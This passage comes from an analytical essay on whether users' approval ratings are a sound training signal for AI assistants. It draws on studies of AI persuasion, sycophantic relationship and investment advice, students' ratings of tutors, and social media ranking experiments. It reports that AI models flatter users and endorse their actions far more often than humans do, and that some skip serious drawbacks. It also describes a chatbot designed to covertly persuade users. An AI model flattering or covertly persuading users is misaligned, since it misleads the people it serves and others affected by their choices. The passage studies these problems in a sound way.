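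Much of this influence may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

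Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a long political argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the large effects in studies haven't appeared in real politics.

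These results should lower estimates of how much an assistant can change a country's politics by slanting its answers. They are weaker evidence about training on approval, because the covert chatbot argued against its users, whereas approval rewards an assistant for agreeing with them. Nobody in this experiment spent eight weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them. A chatbot that agrees with everyone could move the two sides further apart without changing the average opinion, while one that argues for a single policy pushes everyone in the same direction.

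### Who bears the cost of a false belief?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people vote on a measure that would cost each of them £100, and that one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. A voter whom an assistant has misled into supporting it loses, on average,

$$£100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = £0.00001$$

which is a thousandth of a penny. The expected loss to all ten million voters together is £100. If the voter enjoyed the misleading answer at all, his thumbs-up may be an accurate report of what it did for him. As with the landlord's misleading letter, the cost falls almost entirely on other people.

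Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) applies the term to polarization, which he says damages democratic institutions and economic stability.

One reply is that people care about more than their own money. Many vote for what they think is best for the country, and most would rather not be fooled. Advanced Television reports that support for impartial news remains high even as people turn to other sources. Accuracy usually serves users too, judged by what they would accept on reflection. For those users, the harm to others is an extra reason to value accuracy, and the argument from that harm is needed only for people who truly don't mind being wrong.

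Costello and colleagues also found that false beliefs may spread less than feared. People's mock social media posts improved considerably after a conversation debunking a conspiracy theory, while a conversation promoting one had little effect on their posts. Still, a misled voter can affect others without posting anything.

The more serious objection is about who decides which beliefs are harmful. Opponents and supporters of higher immigration may each think the other side's opinion harms the country. If harm to other citizens were enough reason to overrule users, a company could use it to justify training an assistant towards its own politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that control persuasive models could tilt political contests by choosing which positions the models promote.

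Even a well-meant goal such as reducing polarization has this problem. In one of Walter's experiments, conversations with AI reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. That may be welcome, but the truth about a factual dispute need not lie in the middle, so bringing people closer together doesn't necessarily inform them. The harm to other citizens is a good reason to insist on accurate facts and a fair account of the arguments, but not to choose people's conclusions for them.

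### Which civic questions have a checkable answer?

How much weight ratings deserve depends on whether anyone can check the answer. Questions about voting procedure are the clearest case where someone can. If a woman who has just moved house asks whether she can still register to vote, the law and the date determine the correct answer. But she can't tell whether the answer she gets is right, and she will probably prefer a "yes". If the "yes" is wrong, she may not find out until she gets to the polling station, and the candidate she supports loses a vote.

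For such questions, a developer can check an answer's accuracy against the election authority's published rules without asking users, as long as it keeps up with changes and knows which area the user lives in. Users' ratings are still useful for finding out whether the instructions were easy to follow.

No official source can settle whether a country should have the death penalty. Hall argues that such questions have no ground truth, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which values matter most. In the slant study, an Alibaba model answered that the death penalty should be abolished, and users saw this as left-leaning. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides.

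Users on each side of a dispute are good judges of whether an answer puts their case as they would put it, which an expert grader may not know. An answer about the death penalty that satisfies both supporters and opponents has probably represented the dispute fairly. Its factual claims, such as how many prisoners a state has executed, still need a separate check.

Neutrality can be a fault on the difficult questions, where the evidence is overwhelming but the answer divides people politically. Hall's example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society. Ratings from both parties could push an assistant towards this sort of evasion whenever one side disputes a well-established fact. Hall says deciding which evidence counts as settled is enormously difficult. He suggests that companies disclose when their models assert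 a factual conclusion or default to neutrality, and how they test those choices, so that outsiders can dispute them.

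## How do ratings fare in personal advice, teaching and money, and where can they be trusted?

A developer who distrusts users' ratings of personal advice has no official answer to use instead, because no authority can rule on whether, for example, a man owes his sister an apology. For questions about who may register to vote, the developer could use the rules that an election authority publishes. Teaching and investing produce measurable results, such as exam marks and account balances, but these usually arrive long after the user has rated the help.

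### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. The researchers measured how often 11 models took the user's side, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how this affects users.

The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models' rate of affirming users' actions was 49 percentage points higher than humans' rate. Cheng and colleagues report this gap as "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated it as "49 percent more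 likely". On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, more than twice as often.

The 49 appears to be an average of three figures: that gap of 48 points, the 51% of Reddit posters the models sided with, and the 47% of harmful acts the models endorsed. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers picked posts that the forum had condemned, and they report no human rate for the harmful acts. Only the 48-point gap compares models with people on questions that people might have answered either way.

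These rates also leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up most of the total. Counts in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint let us include those replies for the requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 12% of all their replies and criticised it in 19%. Most models endorsed it more often than human advisers did, with rates ranging from 11% to 40%, and all of them criticised it much less often, in only 2% to 7% of replies.

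In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man announced his wife's pregnancy to his family at Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either told them they were in the right or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns.

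In the live conversations, people who got the flattering replies rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

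People in the live conversations also rated the flattering assistant's answers 9% higher for quality, said they were 13% more likely to use it again, and trusted its competence and integrity more. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as disempowering, Claude's users chose when to give a rating. Cheng and colleagues instead assigned people to an assistant at random, so the flattery must have caused the higher ratings.

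The comparison was harsh, though, because the researchers told the other assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the story. They had also looked for conflicts in which either side might have a case, so some participants were presumably in the right and marked the assistant down for a wrong verdict. The imagined disputes don't have this problem, because outsiders had already judged them, and people still rated the flattering answer higher. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people reward an assistant for telling them they are right, whether or not they are, but they can't show how a balanced answer would have scored.

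Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) does compare an agreeing assistant with one that presents several perspectives without taking a side, but it measures a different harm, that dealing with other people comes to feel like harder work.

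One of the experiments also separated flattery from friendliness, which Naveed and Fain couldn't do in their study of agreeable assistants. Cheng and colleagues rewrote each reply in a warm, chatty style while keeping the content the same. Warmth didn't change how justified people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a flattering answer sound colder wouldn't make it safer. In a neutral style, flattery raised people's trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7, but in a warm style this effect almost disappeared. Quality ratings showed the same pattern, though not significantly. An assistant that gives unwelcome advice kindly may therefore lose less approval than the main result suggests.

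In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University replied that questions about method and interpretation remained. In extracts quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng objects that highly rated comments from strangers may be a poor guide to how people normally advise each other, since humans flatter too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

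In their response, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is right for an assistant that people use as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many users expect an assistant to be impartial. A friend might flatter more than a stranger but has to live with the consequences, so it isn't obvious which way the comparison would shift with friends as judges. Meng's objection about the baseline matters for the 48-point gap but not for the three experiments, which compared one assistant's replies with another's.

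### Do students rate the teaching that teaches them most?

Exams measure teaching independently of students' opinions, and researchers have often compared the two. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned physics students either to a polished lecture or to a class where they worked on problems themselves, with the same material and handouts. The students who worked on problems learned more but felt that they had learned less. Students can mistake the struggle of solving a problem for a failure to understand it, and a fluent explanation for their own understanding.

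Studies of whole courses also suggest that ratings are a poor guide to learning. Universities often teach one course in several sections, each with its own teacher, so researchers can check whether sections with higher-rated teachers do better in exams. Older reviews found that they did. Uttl and colleagues (2017) reanalysed this research and found that the link came mostly from small studies, while large ones found little or none. If the correlation between ratings and learning is close to zero, choosing a tutor's answers by students' ratings will make the tutor more popular without changing how much students learn. Deslauriers and colleagues' result suggests that ratings could make the tutor worse when the choice is between explaining a solution and having the student attempt the problem.

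AI tutors have produced very different results in trials that measured learning. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Their teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student past about 10% of their classmates. Google makes the tutor, but the team registered its plan in advance.

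*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor designed to coach students without giving them the answers, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Over a school year, students with access to Khan Academy's exercises and the tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, about what the exercises achieve without AI. Students used the tutor infrequently and rarely discussed mathematics with it in depth. According to Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors*, they mostly ignored it, asked it about other things or tried to talk it into giving them the answers.

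*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and mathematics classes whose instructors designed their own AI tools, and found that learning improved.

These trials mainly measured how much students learned and how much they used the tutor, not how much they liked it, so the trials can't settle whether the best-liked tutor teaches best. Still, if the tutor had given the Tennessee students the answers they asked for, it would probably have earned more thumbs-up from them, and they would have had less practice.

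Other studies did record students' opinions. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,235 pieces of code that students on an introductory programming course had submitted to two AI tutors. How helpful students found the feedback was more closely associated with whether they acted on it, and did so correctly, than with its teaching quality. That is a sensible standard for students who need to fix a program, but a tutor that writes the correction for them also meets it. In a semester-long experiment described in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, students with access to AI gave their instructor better marks for preparation and use of class time than students without it, although both groups expected similar grades. Expected grades are a weak measure of learning, but access to a chatbot shouldn't change how well prepared an instructor is. The students'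 general satisfaction probably influenced their answers to specific questions.

Students' behaviour can also be a useful sign of learning. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 students an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Before and after, the students took a practice test modelled on the GRE, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, and matched human tutoring overall. In the mathematics sessions, students who sent more messages got more practice questions right, and those who got more right improved more. Keen students may do more of everything, so this doesn't prove that a more engaging tutor teaches better. But these students faced a test within the hour, which gave them a good reason to spend time on what helped.

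### Do investors prefer the better adviser?

Around half of the people surveyed for *AI Financial Advice* (2026) said they used AI for advice about their own money. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell when such advice is good. Participants played an investor with a set profile, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. They discussed four shares with an AI adviser and ranked them, and the researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's for the same profile.

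Thirty-one people tried two advisers built on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, one prompted to be outgoing and agreeable and the other to be reserved and conscientious. People's rankings had an average correlation of 0.12 with the expert's after they talked to the outgoing adviser, compared with 0.26 after they talked to the reserved one. Yet they were more willing to use the outgoing adviser, scoring it 5.46 out of 7 against 4.89. The outgoing adviser used more positive language and tended to skip serious drawbacks.

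People often cite this result as proof that users prefer worse financial advice, but the difference in advice could easily be chance. If someone ranks four shares at random, the correlation with the expert's ranking has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. For two advisers with 31 people each, the difference between the averages then has a standard error of roughly

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.58}{\sqrt{31}} \approx 0.15$$

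The observed difference was 0.14.

The other half of the study is more convincing. Twenty-nine people compared an adviser that had no information about the investor with one that had first collected the investor's preferences. When the second adviser had recorded most of those preferences correctly, its users' rankings of shares had a correlation of 0.48 with the expert's, against 0.11 for the uninformed adviser. When it had recorded them incorrectly, the correlation was −0.23, so it was leading people towards the wrong shares.

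Participants barely noticed the improvement. When the informed adviser had understood them, they gave it higher average scores on all seven questions, but no single difference was statistically significant. Their ratings may therefore contain some information about the quality of advice, which a company with millions of users could detect. But the adviser's manner may affect ratings more. Good personalised advice raised people's willingness to use the adviser by 0.29 points, while an outgoing personality raised it by 0.58. The samples were small, and people playing a role with no money at stake may be less attentive than real investors.

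Waiting for the result before asking for a rating wouldn't help much with long-term savings. Suppose a woman invests £10,000 in a fund that earns 5% a year before charges. After 30 years she would have about £43,200 with no charges, or about £32,400 if charges took one percentage point a year. Her money more than triples either way, so she may be grateful to the adviser who recommended the expensive fund without realising that the charges left her with £10,800 less.

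### Where is approval a sound target?

Takayanagi and colleagues note that an assistant can ask "do you like horror movies?" and expect a useful reply. But an inexperienced investor can't usefully answer when asked to choose between bonds and exchange-traded funds. People know their own taste in films, and no expert can correct them about it. Approval is a sound target when an answer's quality depends mostly on the user's reaction to it, or when the user can test the answer immediately.

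Tone is the simplest case. Some people want brisk answers and others want encouragement, and each can tell on reading whether they got it. But a change in tone can bring a change in content, as it did with the outgoing adviser who skipped the drawbacks. A developer can separate the two as Cheng and colleagues did, by writing the same content in two styles, so that users' choices between them can reward only the style.

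Ratings are also a good guide to format, since a cook in the middle of a recipe knows that she wants numbered steps. They are less reliable on length. Readers know how much they want to read, but they can't tell when an answer has left out a warning they needed. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people felt they had learned more from an AI that made more claims, whether or not the claims were true. Ratings are a good guide to length once someone else has decided what the answer must include.

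Fiction has no hidden facts for the reader to miss. If a story moves its reader, it has done what they wanted, and most people would stand by that judgement a week later. The difficulty is that tastes differ. Suppose 60% of readers prefer an unhappy ending and 40% a happy one. A model that ignores who is reading gets the most approval by always writing the unhappy ending, which pleases 60%. If it varied its endings in the same proportions as the readers' tastes, it would please only

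$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$$

Training on everyone's ratings together favours the most popular ending. A model that used each reader's past ratings to choose their ending could please nearly all readers.

Users are the right judges of the assistant's poem, but not of its praise for their own. Naveed and Fain had GPT-5.4-mini comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work with and without the remark that the user really liked the piece. When the two sets of comments differed in warmth, those made after the remark were warmer 94.7% of the time for the ordinary version and 65.2% of the time for the version told to put accuracy first.

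However, the stricter feedback didn't always help people more. In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them with one of the assistants. Those who used the accurate version made longer additions than those who used a mildly flattering one, but the quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly. On an easy task like this, a developer may gain little by accepting lower user approval in return for franker feedback.

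Ratings can also be trusted more on tasks where users can test the answer immediately. Someone who asks for a formula to add up a column of expenses can compare the total with a receipt. Northcutt and colleagues found some evidence that users' objections are informative in such cases. Students in their study could press a button to disagree with a tutor's answer to a practice question. The tutors whose questions experts rated highest tended to draw fewer objections (rank correlation 0.77), though students may have objected to some correct answers.

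An immediate test covers only what the user tries. A spreadsheet formula may give the right total today but leave out every row the user adds next month, and a program that runs perfectly may store its users' passwords where anyone can read them.

### One request, two kinds of quality

Most requests combine something the user can judge with something they can't, so the topic of a conversation is too crude a guide to whether its rating can be trusted.

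| Request | What the user can judge | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|
| An essay on the causes of the First World War | Whether it reads well | A wrong date or an invented quotation |
| Advice after a quarrel | Whether the assistant listened | The other person's side |
| Help with fractions | Whether the explanation was clear | Whether they could solve the next problem alone |
| Choosing a pension fund | Whether they understood the options | Charges that compound for decades |
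| A spreadsheet formula | Whether today's total is right | Whether it will work with new rows |

A user who gives the war essay a thumbs-up is probably right that it reads well. But a reward model gets one label for the whole essay, which doesn't show that the user was approving of the prose. If vivid essays contain more invented quotations than dull ones, training on these ratings will make invented quotations more common, even though no user asked for them or knowingly approved of them.

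As with medical answers, asking users to rate accuracy separately may not solve this. A developer would do better to check the facts first and then let users choose among the essays that passed. The users' preference for vivid prose would then do no harm, because all the essays would be accurate.

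## What happened when social media feeds were ranked by something other than engagement?

Social media companies encountered the difference between what people respond to and what is good for them years before AI companies did. Researchers have since tested other ways of ranking posts on thousands of real users, in some cases for six months, which is long enough to look for changes that can't be seen in a user's rating of a single answer.

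A feed has far more posts available than anyone will read, so software scores each post for each user and puts the highest scores at the top. As Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) explain in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the core of the score is typically a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$, such as liking or sharing the post, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For an insult about a politician, the chances are 4% and 6%. If a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 5, the photo scores 0.15 and the insult 0.34. If comments have weight 0 instead, the photo ranks higher, with 0.10 to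 the insult's 0.04.

### Did Twitter's users want what its algorithm showed them?

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for two minutes. That February, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The last answer is a *stated preference*, meaning what people say they want when asked, as opposed to what their behaviour suggests.

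The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility between political groups (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Overall, people wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they wanted the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent longer on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed, so time spent was a poor sign of whether they valued the political tweets it showed them.

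Milli and colleagues then simulated the feed that users had asked for. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other side, and almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and users' feelings about their opponents were not significantly better.

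Surveying people about what they want to see helps correct for impulsive choices, but a Democrat who stops to think may still want to read attacks on Republicans. A thumbs-up for an assistant's answer is more like a survey answer than like lingering on a tweet, so it probably has the same weakness.

The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side that anyone could have wanted. The researchers also tried a variation that broke ties between tweets the user had rated equally by ranking the less hostile one higher. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without giving people more from their own side, and the tweets it favored were ones users wanted just as much. A developer could do the same with an assistant by choosing the more accurate of two answers that users like equally well.

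A later experiment tested how such feeds affect people's beliefs. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026), Jason Burton and colleagues had 500 Americans vote 72 short posts up or down. They then showed 1,000 other people feeds of three posts, ranked in one of five ways, and asked about their beliefs before and after. The feed of posts approved by the reader's own political side left people with less accurate and more polarized beliefs than any other feed, but people rated it more insightful. Ranking posts by whether they were likely to improve the group's accuracy improved people's factual judgements compared with both random and engagement-based ranking.

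Three posts in one sitting are very different from a real feed. But this experiment is unusually similar to training an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the votes were explicit approval and the personalised feed showed each side what its members approved of.

### What did platforms learn from surveys and quality scores?

Cunningham and colleagues summarise a day-long workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and add public evidence such as leaked Facebook documents. Many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be lower quality, and several thought engagement and quality conflicted most for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked civic and health content differently from other content.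 Martinez's team suggested a similar exception for patients' ratings of doctors after visits for respiratory infections.

Most platforms also use *quality scores*, which rate a post the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait or as informative. These scores can take a long time to benefit the company. Facebook stopped using some of them to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than them. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, and in tests that short both quality measures would have looked like mistakes.

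Platforms can also ask a random sample of users about particular posts. This reduces the problem of who leaves a rating, since the most active users no longer supply most of the data. Five of the seven platforms did this and trained models to predict everyone else's answers. One reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. By the selection formula used earlier for assistants' answers, picking the best of 16 posts with such a model would improve the average survey answer by

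$$0.2 \times 1.77 \approx 0.35$$

standard deviations. That is a useful gain from a weak signal. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the question of whether a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. Most people will agree that a post was worth their time, so answers bunch at the top of the scale. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Workshop participants also found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world.

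Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis in 2020 found that the posts with the greatest reach drew more "bad for the world" answers than average and fewer "good for the world" ones. Facebook meant to use the answers to support demoting such posts. Former employees have claimed that the company picked this question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial change. A company could do the same with an assistant and present its own decision as what users want.

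Complaints were informative on Facebook even though users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. The company used clicks on the "X" that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. When it ranked posts using those predictions, the share of people who said a post helped them understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

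Giving users settings to adjust did much less. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use the ranking controls. In one Meta test, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn this option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If an AI company lets users choose between frankness and flattery, most of them will therefore still get whichever one the company sets as the default.

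### Did five alternative rankings make people less hostile?

*Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest independent attempt to reduce this gap by changing feeds. The researchers held a competition for new ranking methods, picked three entries and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual feeds.

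"Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a report that Texas produced more solar energy than California. "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

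Stray and colleagues measured polarization with an index that combined how warmly people said they felt towards each party's voters, on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they said they were having friends from each party. In the table, polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and a negative number for experience means people reported a worse experience.

| Ranking | Polarization | Experience | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
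|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| All five, as published | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

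Together the five rankings reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The thermometer gap between the parties, about 40 degrees on average, narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That would reverse about two and a half years of the long-term American trend, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a narrowing of about 3 degrees to no change. Roughly half of the overall effect came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which is less appealing than feeling warmer towards the other.

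Only Add News and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" significantly reduced polarization by themselves. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to rewarding approval from both sides, did not, but its margin of error would allow an effect as large as theirs, so this isn't good evidence that the idea fails. Diverse Approval also relied on GPT-4o-mini's estimates of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would like, which the researchers had not systematically checked against real people.

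In the published figures for all five rankings combined, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. These figures are practically identical to the ones Stray and colleagues give for the two bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five rankings gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes a day on X, and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. The published totals are therefore probably for the bridging rankings, which started about a month before the others. The results for individual rankings still show that some ranking changes can reduce polarization without driving people away, at least from X.

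People reported slightly worse experiences when asked whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team did too little user testing, or that news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

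General well-being did not change, and knowledge of the news did not measurably change, even for people whose feeds had extra news. Add News did make people less polarized and a little less satisfied.

The people who stayed in the study may also be unlike most users. The researchers approached more than 250,000 people to find their participants and got 3,739 responses to the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates from every group, so dropout shouldn't have biased the comparison between them. The researchers could change only desktop feeds, but most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that changed its feeds everywhere might see larger effects.

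### Why did earlier experiments on Facebook find nothing?

In 2020, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one hypothesis was that this would reduce affective polarization. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, but users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people less from like-minded sources, also found no effect on polarization.

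A chronological feed removes the engagement predictions but also much of the filtering that keeps bad posts out. Cunningham and colleagues report that this kind of feed increased views of untrustworthy content on Facebook by 70%. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election* notes that the leaked Facebook papers never mention such a feed as a reasonable alternative. The Meta result is therefore weak evidence about what a better signal could do.

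Researchers have found effects when they changed specific content instead. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. They moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes down some users' feeds, and in a parallel experiment they added such posts to other users' feeds. Altogether, 1,256 people took part for ten days, with no changes to their feeds in the first three.

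People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval, 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more became 2.5 degrees cooler. The group that saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in a survey afterwards. Likes, reposts and time spent didn't change significantly, and three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Stray and colleagues compare this with their own 1.5 degrees, but they measured the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party.

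The effect may also depend on whether the algorithm is being turned on or off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks of 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study both changes.

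Turning the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed increased their engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who were switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off for people who had been using it didn't change these opinions. Affective polarization didn't change in either case.

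The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. This could explain the Meta result, since that experiment also turned off an algorithm people had been using for years. But only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may react differently from others. The direction of the shift also reflects X in 2023 and is weak evidence about engagement ranking elsewhere.

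### Can removing hostile posts make people feel worse?

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of their 664 participants for six weeks. A classifier predicted what share of human raters would call each text rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and the extension hid anything above 0.33.

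Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts wasn't the cause. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where strangers discuss shared topics. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. The researchers conclude that people had lost contact with what their friends and allies were talking about, even if much of it was unpleasant.

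This is a large effect from a small study. It also fits poorly with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where moving toxic posts down the feed left well-being unchanged, with a margin of error that excludes a decline of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. But the two experiments used different questions, and people who keep scrolling can still see posts that were moved down. Until someone repeats the study, its result is a reason to measure mental health whenever a company removes something people seem better off without.

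### How much of this applies to AI assistants?

A feed can show only what people have already posted. If every post about a strike is one-sided, no ranking will produce a fair account of it, but an assistant can write one. A good training signal is therefore more valuable for an assistant than for a feed, and a bad one is more dangerous. A feed that rewards flattery can show only posts that happen to flatter the reader, while an assistant can write flattery based on what the user has just told it.

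The loneliness result probably applies least to AI assistants, because their answers don't come from the user's friends. Effects that work through other people, such as politicians changing what they post to suit the ranking, also have no close equivalent.

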